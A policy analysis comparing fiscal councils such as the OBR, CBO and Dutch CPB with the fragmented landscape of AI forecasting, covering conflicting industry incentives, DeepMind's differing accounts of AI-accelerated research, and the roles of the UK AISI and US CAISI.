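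The section exempts temporary measures that respond to an emergency, such as a pandemic, and leaves the definition of an emergency to the Charter. It requires the Treasury to request a forecast before the announcement, but does not itself require the minister to wait for the result. The OBR cannot block a tax cut. A Chancellor who repeated the mini-budget would break the law and face an unwelcome costing, but Parliament could still pass the measures.

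### The early release of November 2025

The OBR's worst crisis was its own fault. On 26 November 2025, people outside the office opened its report on the Budget, which contained all the main measures, before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave her speech. A Reuters news alert quoting the report, reproduced by the BBC (2025), was timestamped 11:40.

The OBR had misconfigured its website, so the protections meant to keep the document private did not work. City AM's *Budget documents accessed thousands of times before release* reports that the first IP address to open the document had already tried 32 times that morning. PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation* reports that an investigation led by the OBR's non-executive members called the leak the "worst failure" in the office's 15 years and found "heavy damage" to its reputation.

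Hughes resigned within a week and took full personal responsibility. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, then analysed the website's logs for *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026). City AM reports that the agency found no sign of a hostile attack. But the agency found that outsiders had opened the March 2025 forecast early 16 times, not just once as the first investigators had thought.

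On the agency's advice, the OBR moved its market-sensitive reports to GOV.UK, the government's shared website, and the Treasury published the March 2026 forecast there on its behalf. In June the OBR (2026) described interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and its own site, and tighter security while it prepares forecasts. These changes make another early release less likely, but they make an independent office rely on the government to publish its work. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, felt the need to say publicly that the Treasury would not interfere with the March report.

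The mistake came just after the OBR had lowered its productivity forecast, when ministers and commentators were already complaining about its influence. It gave critics a good reason, unrelated to its forecasts, to attack the office. Even so, the two remaining members wrote in the OBR's annual report that they had come under "no pressure" from ministers, advisers or officials to change their analysis. This is the office's own account, but a false statement would have been risky because the report goes to Parliament.

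### The Treasury Committee's verdict

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR 11 days after Hughes resigned. After four hearings and 27 written submissions, it published its report in September 2026. The announcement of the report, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), rejects any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. The committee found that calls for reform often come from people who want more room to spend, and that changing the forecaster is no substitute for a coherent economic policy.

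Hillier said some policymakers describe the OBR as "a wielder of dark powers" over the Treasury. She thinks its forecasts matter so much because Chancellors choose to leave themselves very small margins. The committee recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which would have no bearing on the fiscal rules, and a parliamentary debate on the OBR's 50-year projections.

A committee of the House of Lords had defended the OBR earlier in the year. Its chair, the Labour peer Stewart Wood, called criticisms of the office "misguided", according to City AM's *Labour peer tells Reeves not to use headroom as 'piggy bank'*.

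Britain also changed its prime minister and Chancellor in 2026. Unlike Kwarteng, the incoming Chancellor, John Healey (Institute for Government, *Budget 2026*, 2026), followed the procedure. The OBR gave him an assessment of the economy and public finances on 20 July. He announced the Budget date on 31 July, which gave the office more than the required ten weeks' notice, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). The forecast appeared with the Budget in October.

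### Attacks on the CBO

In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the Senate version of President Trump's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Trump and his allies accused the office of favouring Democrats and underestimating growth, although its director, Phillip Swagel, had served in the Treasury under George W. Bush, a Republican.

Senate Republicans also avoided the CBO's usual estimate by measuring the bill against a baseline in which the 2017 tax cuts continued, rather than against current law. This made renewing the cuts appear free, and the same bill then reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The CBO published both figures, and the Senate used the more favorable one. The CBO remained independent, but its usual estimate lost much of its influence over the vote.

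A House committee held an oversight hearing on the CBO in November 2025. Such hearings can be hostile, but they are a normal part of working for a legislature. Elmendorf told the British MPs that a senator once said to an earlier director, "You are not God". The dispute over growth continued into 2026, when the CBO again forecast a lower rate than the White House did.

The CBO still publishes forecasts and cost estimates. Its director's term ends on 3 January 2027, just as Republicans give up control of Congress, so the choice of the next director will be a better guide to the office's future than the criticism has been.

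In 2017 some House Republicans attacked the CBO more directly, proposing to abolish the division that estimates the cost of bills. The Republican-majority House rejected the idea by more than 300 votes to just over 100. Evidently many Republicans who disliked the CBO's estimates still wanted to keep the office.

### Hungary's first council

Hungary set up a fiscal council in 2009 under György Kopits, a former IMF economist. It had three members and a professional staff who produced their own forecasts. After Viktor Orbán's government took office in 2010, the council criticised its budget plans. By the end of the year the government had removed the council's funding, and the staff lost their jobs.

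Hungary's parliament replaced the council with a new one made up of a chair, the governor of the central bank and the head of the state audit office, and gave it no comparable staff. The constitution adopted in 2011 gave the new council a veto over the budget. Chote told the Treasury Committee that only one of the 55 councils can stall a budget, and he presumably meant Hungary's. The council became one of the most powerful in the world on paper, but it no longer had the analysts it would need to judge a budget independently.

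The first Hungarian council also had legal protections, but Orbán's party held two thirds of the seats in parliament and could change any law. In Britain an ordinary majority can do this. The Finance Act 2026, for example, cut the OBR's required assessments of the fiscal rules from two a year to one. The OBR welcomed the change because it left more room in the spring report for risks and long-term problems. A hostile government could use the same procedure to take away the OBR's right to information.

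A council is safest when politicians in several parties expect to need it. Members of today's majority in Congress, for example, know they may soon be in opposition and need the CBO. Hungary's council was less than two years old when it came under attack, so it had not had time to win that kind of support.

### Appearing impartial

Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that the CBO's reputation began with its very negative reviews of President Jimmy Carter's proposals. Carter was a Democrat, and members of the Democratic-controlled Congress that appointed the first director had expected a friendly office. Elmendorf said that during his own time as director he still felt he had to earn the office's reputation "every day".

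Van Geest said a council has to explain each disagreement with the government in terms that anyone can check. The Dutch government recently set aside a large sum for defence. CPB forecast that less would be spent and explained that the ministry was unlikely to find the people and equipment in time. A council can also show what a plan implies without calling it unrealistic. If the government freezes spending on primary schools while the number of pupils rises, CPB can report how many more children each teacher will have.

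A forecaster also needs to be consistent about which policies it assesses. By law, the CBO is supposed to estimate the cost of every bill that a committee of either chamber approves, so it cannot single out bills that embarrass one party. The OBR has found consistency harder. One MP pointed out that it had estimated the economic effects of a planning bill but not those of an employment rights bill going through Parliament at the same time. Since November 2025 the OBR has counted a policy's effect on the economy's capacity only if it reaches 0.1% of potential output by the final year of the forecast. Elmendorf noted that any threshold is unfair in its own way, because a policy just below it counts as zero.

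Both former heads advised against asking the OBR to cost opposition parties' election promises. CPB has long done this in the Netherlands, where parties have to negotiate a coalition after the election and want detailed plans. Many of the people van Geest consulted in Britain feared the same work would make the OBR look partisan.

CPB also learned that sharing a forecast privately with ministers can make the bureau look like the government's ally. Its summer forecast used to be secret until parliament opened in September, but it kept leaking from the government, and opposition parties complained that they were at a disadvantage. At first, the bureau published the forecast as soon as it leaked. When the leaks continued, CPB began publishing the forecast every August.

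## Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

Better forecasts probably improve decisions, but by less than supporters of fiscal councils sometimes claim. Governments with stronger councils exceed their debt limits by slightly less, and lenders charge less interest to governments that have fiscal rules. However, the best-known estimate of how much interest Britain saves credits the Office for Budget Responsibility with savings that come from having a fiscal rule at all. Critics of the British system complain that ministers now react to every change in the forecast, including changes that are mostly noise.

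### From forecast to budget

A council cannot set a tax or cancel a programme, so its forecast can affect policy only by influencing other people. Beetsma and Debrun's *Fiscal Councils* presents a model in which a council with no power over the budget still reduces excessive borrowing, because it helps the public judge the quality of fiscal policy. Suppose the deficit is 5% of GDP instead of the 3% the government promised. Voters may blame bad luck, and a government that expects them to forgive it has little reason to be careful. If the council shows that a recession accounts for only half a percentage point of the overshoot, ministers have to explain the other 1.5 points.

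Lenders can also act on the forecasts. An investor who suspects that a deficit forecast is too optimistic will want a higher interest rate to cover the risk, so a forecast that investors trust should make government borrowing cheaper.

The most direct effect is on ministers. Once an independent institution makes the forecast, a minister who is about to miss a fiscal rule has to find the money, change the rule or openly break it. This depends on there being a rule and on the minister caring about it.

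There is a little evidence that councils affect political debate. *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, an IMF study (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), measured how much of each party's manifesto called for smaller deficits or limits on spending. Between 1990–2009 and 2010–22, that share fell in countries with no rules or councils. It fell less, or rose, where rules or councils were strong, a difference of about 0.7 percentage points. But a country may have a strong council because its voters already worry about deficits.

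### Do governments keep their rules?

Better forecasts often don't lead to better decisions. *The Return to Fiscal Rules* (Caselli and colleagues, 2022) found that countries had exceeded their deficit limits 50% of the time since 2004 and their debt limits 42% of the time, even though fiscal councils multiplied over the same period.

Beetsma and colleagues, whose results on forecast bias were uncertain, also found tentative evidence that countries with a council complied more with their fiscal rules. Acalin and colleagues compared strong councils with weak ones, using data from 64 countries for 2000 to 2023. Moving from near the bottom of their index of council strength to near the top was associated with a reduction in the breach of the debt limit equal to 1.5% of the country's usual debt, or 1.2% of GDP for a country whose debt is normally 80% of GDP. Public debt exceeded the limit by an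 average of 25% of GDP in most countries, so this reduction would be about a twentieth of the excess. A stronger debt rule was associated with a reduction four times as large.

Even the small effect may be due to chance. Acalin and colleagues call an estimate robust if it is larger than its standard error, but the usual threshold is about twice the standard error.

Compliance is also an imperfect sign of good decisions, because a government can comply by promising future cuts it never makes. Richard Hughes, the former OBR chair, complained that rolling targets give governments a "constant excuse" to loosen policy now, according to City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves' fiscal rules*. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee wants an extra commitment that, in normal times, debt will be lower in the third year of the forecast than in the first. This would make it harder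 for a government to comply by letting debt rise and then promising a small fall at the end.

### What lenders charge

Economists usually measure a government's borrowing costs by its spread, the extra interest it pays compared with a very safe borrower. Afonso and Jalles (2019), in *Fiscal rules and government financing costs*, studied 34 advanced and 19 emerging economies from 1980 to 2016. They found that a fiscal rule reduced spreads by about 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points over the short and medium term. The result came mainly from the advanced economies, and the countries that benefited were the more fiscally responsible ones. Independent monitoring of the rule from outside government also lowered spreads.

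Countries that adopt fiscal rules may be better borrowers even without them. Thornton and Vasilakis (2017), in *Fiscal rules and government borrowing costs*, tried to account for this by matching countries that adopted rules with similar countries that did not. In data on 101 countries from 1985 to 2010, they still found that rules lowered borrowing costs substantially.

Acalin and colleagues looked at six countries, including Poland, Cyprus and Slovakia, whose rules set out what the government must do when debt gets too high. Slovakia's rule, for example, freezes public-sector wages if debt passes 53% of GDP. Using synthetic control, they compared each country with a weighted mixture of others. Spreads were on average 0.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison group after six months, and 0.75 points lower after a year. Lenders seem to reward commitments that are awkward to escape.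 An independent forecast ought to make a rule more awkward to escape, but none of these comparisons tests that directly.

Caselli and colleagues come closer to testing the role of forecasts. They examined how the price of insurance against government default changed in 34 countries when governments announced spending cuts or tax rises. They then related these changes to how far each government's recent budgets had missed their announced balance. They argue that reducing a deficit is less painful for a government with credible plans because its borrowing costs fall. A council could help a government earn that credibility, but a finance ministry with a good record could too.

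### The £37–55 billion estimate

In February 2026 the Resolution Foundation told Parliament that institutions like the OBR help to reduce borrowing costs, and that academic estimates imply a saving for Britain of £37–55 billion a year. Curtice and colleagues calculated the saving by applying the estimated reduction of 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points to all of Britain's gross government debt, which their results imply is about £3.07 trillion.

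| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in borrowing costs (percentage points) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Gross government debt (£ billion) | 3,070 | 3,070 |
| Saving per year (£ billion) | 37 | 55 |

Curtice and colleagues cite three studies, by Afonso and Jalles, Caselli and colleagues, and Acalin and colleagues. The range in their submission matches the one in Afonso and Jalles, where it is the effect of having a fiscal rule. In the body of the submission, Curtice and colleagues attribute it to "effective fiscal rules" monitored by an independent institution. In the summary, they attribute it to the institution and don't mention the rules.

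The difference matters because many of the rules in Afonso and Jalles's data had no council monitoring them. Their data start in 1980, but Caselli and colleagues count 51 councils in 2021, 37 of them founded after the financial crisis. The estimate therefore largely reflects the effect of rules without a council. Britain also had fiscal rules before 2010, so the OBR's own contribution is any savings beyond those the rules produced.

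Multiplying the discount by the whole debt is also questionable. A government pays the interest rate it agreed when it sold each bond, so a lower rate saves money only on new borrowing. If Britain refinanced a tenth of its debt each year, the saving would be £4–6 billion in the first year and would take ten years to reach the full amount. Much of today's debt was issued after the OBR was created more than 15 years ago, but the full saving would still require the discount to have lasted throughout, and Afonso and Jalles estimated it only over the short and medium term.

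The council probably accounts for some of the saving. A rule that ministers can meet by changing the forecast gives lenders little reassurance, and Afonso and Jalles found a benefit from outside monitoring. Curtice and colleagues also point to the 2022 mini-budget, although the missing forecast was only one cause of that crisis. The OBR would be worth having even if it saved far less than £37 billion. Lowering the average interest rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for any of these studies to detect, would eventually save about £300 million a year, far more than an office of around 50 people costs.

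### War chests and black holes

In *headroom on the headroom*, the economics writer Dan Davies (2026) argues that British fiscal policy has been worse since the OBR began, and blames the way the system works. Headroom is a small difference between very large sums. The government collects more than £1,100 billion a year, so a 1% change in forecast revenue is worth over £11 billion, which was more than the Chancellor's headroom in March 2025. No one can predict these changes, because a competent forecaster will already have included whatever was predictable.

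Each new forecast therefore gives the Chancellor, largely by chance, either spare money to spend (a "war chest") or a shortfall to fill (a "black hole"). Day-to-day services are hard to cut at short notice, so Davies thinks most of the adjustment falls on the investment budget. Stopping and restarting investment makes building more expensive.

A more honest forecast doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. A Chancellor who controlled the forecast could hide a small revision by adjusting an assumption, which is dishonest but keeps policy steady. With an independent forecaster, the revision directly changes the headroom figure.

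The events of 2025 fit his description fairly well. In March, the OBR's forecast of shrinking headroom left Rachel Reeves "scrambling for welfare cuts" (Stewart 2025, *Rachel Reeves v the OBR*, the Guardian). By October, the OBR's reassessment of productivity had made a second tax-raising Budget almost certain.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, sees the same problem but would keep the OBR's role. In *From fiscal rules to fiscal traffic lights* (2026), it blames pass-fail rules that encourage governments to leave as little headroom as possible. It argues that the limit on borrowing has become a target and that policy responds too much to small changes in headroom. The Fraser of Allander Institute's *Unpleasant fiscal arithmetic has nothing to do with the OBR* puts more of the blame on Chancellors. It agrees that the obsession with headroom leads to poor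 choices, but holds whoever is in office responsible for those choices and for the very lax rules they are meant to satisfy.

Meg Hillier says thin margins are the Chancellor's choice. If so, the obvious remedy is a larger margin. The House of Lords committee wants margins large enough to allow for the OBR's unavoidable errors. The IFS has called a larger margin the most straightforward way to make policy more stable, but it means higher taxes or lower spending than the rule requires.

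Davies doesn't think a buffer would work. The OBR's errors are largest around crises, when sudden cuts do the most harm, so the buffer would have to be very big. Keeping policy that tight all the time would hold back an economy that already invests too little. And once everyone expects a Chancellor to keep a buffer, falling below it would count as a failure, much as telling drivers to stay 10% below the speed limit would, in his comparison, create a lower limit.

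The October 2026 Budget was an early test. Conflict in the Middle East cut headroom by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). The same shock would have used up most of the headroom Reeves had in March 2025. Freedman (2026) points out in *The icebergs ahead* that the Chancellor, John Healey, made few substantive changes and let the margin fall. The buffer absorbed the shock, which counts against Davies. But Freedman also thinks Healey was putting off decisions he will have to make in 2027, when he sets spending plans for the rest of the parliament. If he then raises taxes just to restore the old margin, Davies's prediction will look much better.

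Other changes may make policy more stable. At a UK Parliament hearing, the government's side cited the move to assessing the fiscal rules only once a year as one of them. From 2027, the borrowing rule will also have a tolerance range of 0.5% of GDP (about £15 billion) either way before the government has to correct course, according to LabourList's *The OBR and fiscal rules are fuelling the uncertainty* (2025). The range will help if Chancellors aim for the middle of it, but if they plan for a deficit at the very bottom, a small forecast revision will again force them to act.

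### One number or a range

According to City AM, Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has complained that the OBR discusses the risks to its forecast but gives the Chancellor "just one precise number". Even excluding the pandemic, the OBR's borrowing forecasts miss by about £25 billion on average one year ahead, so headroom of £15 billion several years ahead is well within the normal error.

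The OBR acknowledges this uncertainty. According to its contents list, its October 2026 forecast has a section on risks and uncertainties and another on measures whose costings are highly uncertain. But a pass–fail rule requires a yes or a no, and a range that includes both is of little use to a minister who has to announce one of them. In a second article, *a question of capacity*, Davies (2026) accepts that the British press is partly responsible for reducing a long report to two possible messages. He suggests that the OBR state plainly when a surplus is too small, compared with the usual error, to justify a change in policy. This would cost nothing and be harder to ignore than a chapter on uncertainty.

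### Does the OBR undervalue public spending?

Critics also complain that the OBR underestimates the growth that government spending creates. Chote recalls critics accusing the office of thwarting ministers' ambitions and reinforcing a "growth-sapping Treasury orthodoxy". Part of the dispute is over the multiplier, the change in GDP for each extra pound the government spends. Suppose the government spends an extra £10 billion and collects 40% of any extra GDP in revenue.

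| Multiplier | Extra GDP (£ billion) | Extra revenue (£ billion) | Net cost (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The choice of multiplier can therefore halve the apparent cost of a programme, but the spending pays for itself only if the multiplier reaches 2.5. The multiplier also reduces the savings from cuts. If it is 1.5, cutting £10 billion improves the budget by only £4 billion, and a forecaster who assumes 0.5 will predict twice that improvement. If the boost to GDP from spending fades before the year in which the rule applies, the multiplier hardly affects headroom.

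The evidence doesn't clearly support the critics. Acalin and colleagues simulated a debt-funded increase in public investment of 1% of GDP a year for ten years. Each pound eventually added more than a pound to output in an advanced economy with debt of 60% of GDP, but less than 50p in one with debt of 110% or more, because interest rates rose. Britain's gross debt is about 100% of GDP, which is closer to the second case. However, the result depends on the model's assumption that the risk of a debt crisis rises steeply as debt grows. The OBR's recent record doesn't suggest it is too pessimistic either, since its October 2024 growth forecast, which included a boost from extra spending, was too high.

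Davies makes a better argument about the long run. A five-year forecast includes the cost of repairing a bridge now but misses most of the cost of letting it decay, which comes later. A government trying to meet its fiscal rule will therefore tend to neglect the bridge. Davies concludes that a forecast based on such partial information could be worse than none, and that a bias against useful spending does more damage than a dishonest finance minister might.

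The Lords committee replies that ministers are free to go ahead with a policy whether or not the OBR counts its benefits, and that if the policy works, the benefits will appear in later forecasts. That is true, but it doesn't help a Chancellor who has to meet the fiscal rule before the benefits appear. The ten-year forecast that the Treasury Committee recommends would give Parliament better information by letting a government show when an investment should produce benefits. But it would not create any headroom, so the Chancellor's incentive would stay the same.

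### A veto, or a plan?

Stewart wrote that "50-odd nerds" had come to wield extraordinary power. The Lords committee considers such language misguided, because the OBR assesses the government against rules that the government sets itself, and the government may disagree with the OBR's assessment. That is legally correct, but Davies replies that George Osborne created the office to constrain his successors, as Osborne himself said. The claim that the OBR saves billions by disciplining Chancellors is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it has no influence over them. The OBR does have influence, especially when a Chancellor has promised to meet a strict rule, has left almost no margin and needs to keep lenders calm.

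Alec Cairncross raised a related difficulty in 1969, that readers mistake an official forecast for a plan. By his account, Chancellors worried about this more than about being wrong. If the Treasury published a forecast of rising unemployment, people would assume that the government was content to let it rise. The government's opponents could then attack it for its inaction as well as its actions.

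Handing the forecast to the OBR solves only part of this problem. A Chancellor can now say that someone else produced the forecast, but it still shows the expected results of the government's own plans, because the OBR has to assume that the government will follow its stated policy.

Forecasts can also change policy. If a forecast of rising debt embarrasses a Chancellor into raising taxes, borrowing will come in below the forecast. The forecast will look inaccurate because it prompted the tax rise, so a fiscal council's accuracy is not a full measure of its usefulness.

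Curtice and colleagues suggest publishing the OBR's forecast before the Chancellor adds any new measures. The Dutch CPB already does something similar, following its spring and August forecasts with a note on Budget day that explains what the new measures have changed. In Britain, selected details of the forecast seem to have reached the press before the November 2025 Budget, and weeks of speculation followed. Publishing the whole forecast early would be fairer to investors and would let voters see how much of a Budget was the Chancellor's choice. It would also give the opposition several weeks to attack the government over a problem ministers had not yet addressed, which Cairncross said they feared.

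## Who forecasts AI today, and what does each stand to gain?

AI has no official forecast. Companies, governments, campaigners and investors publish their own, and most of them gain something if other people believe it. Fiscal councils were created to deal with a similar problem, but a finance ministry is mainly tempted to be optimistic, whereas an AI company can gain by giving one audience a high forecast and another a low one. Several bodies that are somewhat independent of the companies now assess AI. Those with the best access to unreleased models mostly measure current systems, while those that publish forecasts with specific dates rely mostly on public information.

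### A map of interests

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as run a month-long software project without help by the end of 2028. A risk forecast predicts how likely or how large a harm from AI will be, such as a 5% chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a power grid before 2030. An organisation can want one forecast to be high and the other low.

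| Who | Possible gain from high capability forecasts | Possible gain from low capability forecasts | Possible gain from high risk forecasts | Possible gain from low risk forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, customers, recruits | Fewer safety duties | A reputation for powerful products; rules that small rivals cannot afford | Lighter regulation |
| Governments | Faster forecast growth | Less pressure to prepare for job losses | A case for controlling companies | Investment from AI companies |
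| Safety groups | Urgency | Little | Donations and influence | Little |
| Critics of the industry | Little | An audience for scepticism | Support for regulation | A case against the safety groups |
| Investors | A higher price for shares they own | Profit from betting against those shares | Sales for security firms they own | Lower costs for companies they own |

Knowing a forecaster's interests helps readers decide what to check, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong. Many people at AI companies expected rapid progress before they owned any shares, and many people join safety groups because they already think the risk is high.

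An AI company benefits most clearly from high forecasts of AI capability when it raises money. Suppose it needs $10 billion, and investors value it at ten times the revenue they expect in three years. If they expect $20 billion, the company is worth $200 billion and has to give up 5% of its shares. If they expect $5 billion, it is worth $50 billion and has to give up 20%.

Listed companies face the same pressure. In October 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day. Investors disliked its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year, according to Morris (2026), whose Financial Times interview appeared in Arabic in Al Bayan. A company that spends this much has to persuade shareholders that much better AI is coming.

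Regulation creates the opposite incentive. A company that might have to pay for extra tests or delay a product gains if officials think the danger is small or distant.

Some people think companies gain from forecasts of high risk too, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and takes the industry's warnings seriously himself, mentions the view that they are "galaxy brained marketing" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 407*). In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California law his company had supported exempted firms with revenue below $500 million a year. His reply addresses the charge about small firms but not the claim that the warnings are marketing.

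Governments also have mixed interests. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises to expand British AI firms and to protect the country from AI threats in the same package. Forecasts of high AI capability can also help with a budget by justifying a higher productivity forecast. The OBR's 2025 cut to its productivity forecast lowered forecast revenue by about £17 billion a year, so an equal increase would raise it by about as much. In countries where the finance ministry makes the productivity forecast, AI gives ministers a new reason for optimism that is hard to disprove.

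A government that wants control over a company can gain from a forecast of high risk. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to it, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the government had shown almost none of its evidence and that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. Hadfield also has an interest, because she helped devise the system of private inspectors her article recommends.

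Safety groups depend on donors who worry about AI, so a group that concluded the risk was small would find it harder to raise money. Sceptics have readers who like to hear that the industry is exaggerating. Both have less money at stake than the companies, but reputation can be as strong a motive as money. It is hard to change a forecast after years of defending it in public.

Research firms that sell advice to investors gain from being bold as well as from being right, because a forecast of "zero" attracts more attention than one of "10%". In August 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that the odds of Google's AI laboratory catching up with the best models again had "dropped to zero". Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that by 30 September a new Google model had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of tests. SemiAnalysis may still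 have believed its forecast when it made it.

These conflicting interests make bias harder to correct than in budget forecasts. If a finance ministry overestimates growth by 0.4 points on average, readers can subtract 0.4. But if an AI company overestimates to investors and underestimates to regulators by the same amount, its average error is zero, so it counts as unbiased by the usual measure even though it has misled both audiences.

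### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, gave two accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. This matters for capability forecasts because if each model helps to build a better one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement, forecasts that extend past trends will be too low.

The first account came in October, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It found that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some parts of the research, with humans still involved. The news site Decrypt reported that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Argon, scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

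The second account came on 29 November, when the Financial Times published an interview with DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

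Both accounts can be true, because speeding up one part of a process may hardly affect the whole. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from 2025, when a DeepMind coding agent made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster and cut total training time by about 1%. A 23% speedup reduces running time by about 19%, so a 1% overall saving implies that this part took up about 5% of training time. Similarly, DeepMind's figures show that AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

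AI can also contribute much of a laboratory's progress without making that progress faster. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by ten points a year, all through human effort. Further gains then become harder, so the same staff produce only six points a year, and AI tools supply the other four. AI now accounts for 40% of the improvement, but the models still improve by ten points a year.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on why the Gemini 4 models did so well, though the difference may be smaller than it looks. In October, DeepMind credited computing power and investment for Argon's above-trend score. In November, its chief credited self-improvement for the recent leap and the faster releases. Faisal notes that the interview does not directly quote Kavukcuoglu using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and gives no figure for its effect. Morris reports that Kavukcuoglu said in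 the same interview that nothing big had changed overnight and that investments chosen six or seven months earlier were gradually producing results. On DeepMind's podcast ten days earlier, he had said that AI agents controlled some of the computing power used to develop the next models, but that the laboratory was still far from a complete loop, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

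The October account is the better evidence because it included figures and addressed the whole research process. However, each account also suited its audience. Google's safety policy calls for stronger precautions once its models reach certain levels of ability in AI research, so a safety report that finds no acceleration helps Google avoid those precautions. The interview appeared in a financial newspaper the month after Alphabet's shares fell, when investors wanted to hear that the spending was working. This doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. An outsider cannot judge which account is nearer the truth without knowing how long the same models would have taken to build without AI, and Google has not disclosed how much of the improvement came from automated research.

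DeepMind's own staff may not know how much AI helps them either. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The tools of 2026 are far better, so the 19% is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

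Outside observers disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), the report of a workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, describes some who see it as a sign that full automation is coming and others who regard it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues the sceptical case.

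### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded public body that tests advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, decided to create it after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023. He recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the time, the government depended on the companies to tell it where AI was heading, which is one reason it wanted its own experts.

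The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, with no legal separation from ministers. Its GOV.UK page lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, although its own website still lists it under the science department. Ministers control its leadership and its budget, which it puts at £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 it co-issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an announcement of government policy. A fiscal council that co-issued the Chancellor's announcements would soon lose the opposition's trust.

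*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tests many models before their release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, so it has a reason not to upset them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as increasingly delicate as calls for regulation grow.

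AISI's access to models also depends on another country's government, whereas the OBR has never had to worry about a foreign government cutting off its data. *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, by the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name until 2025), records that the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. In 2026 the White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed the decision in October, according to press reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

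The institute also has financial and research ties to companies. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Amazon Web Services, which sells computing power to AI developers, provides free credits for the institute's research programme on alignment, according to a UK government press release. The credits go to researchers, and nothing suggests they have affected AISI's tests. But a similar arrangement would look odd at a fiscal council, as if a bank that held a lot of government bonds paid for the OBR's computers.

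AISI does not publish everything it finds. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish selected results with limits on commercial and security information. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon would itself be dangerous, but it means outsiders cannot check the work as they can check a budget forecast.

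Most of AISI's published work measures present systems. It found that two recent models whose weights anyone can download performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A reader can infer that, if the gap stays the same, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in January will reach freely available models between May and August. AISI itself does not commit to a date and a probability that others could later score.

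### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main body for testing advanced AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed its mandate to focus more on national security and foreign AI, and he did not need a vote in Congress to do so. The administration's AI Action Plan recommends many tasks for the centre but does not require them.

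CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants it to have more. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. AISI's budget is five or six times CAISI's at recent exchange rates. The President requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027, but IFP estimates that it would need $84 million to carry out all the tasks in the plan.

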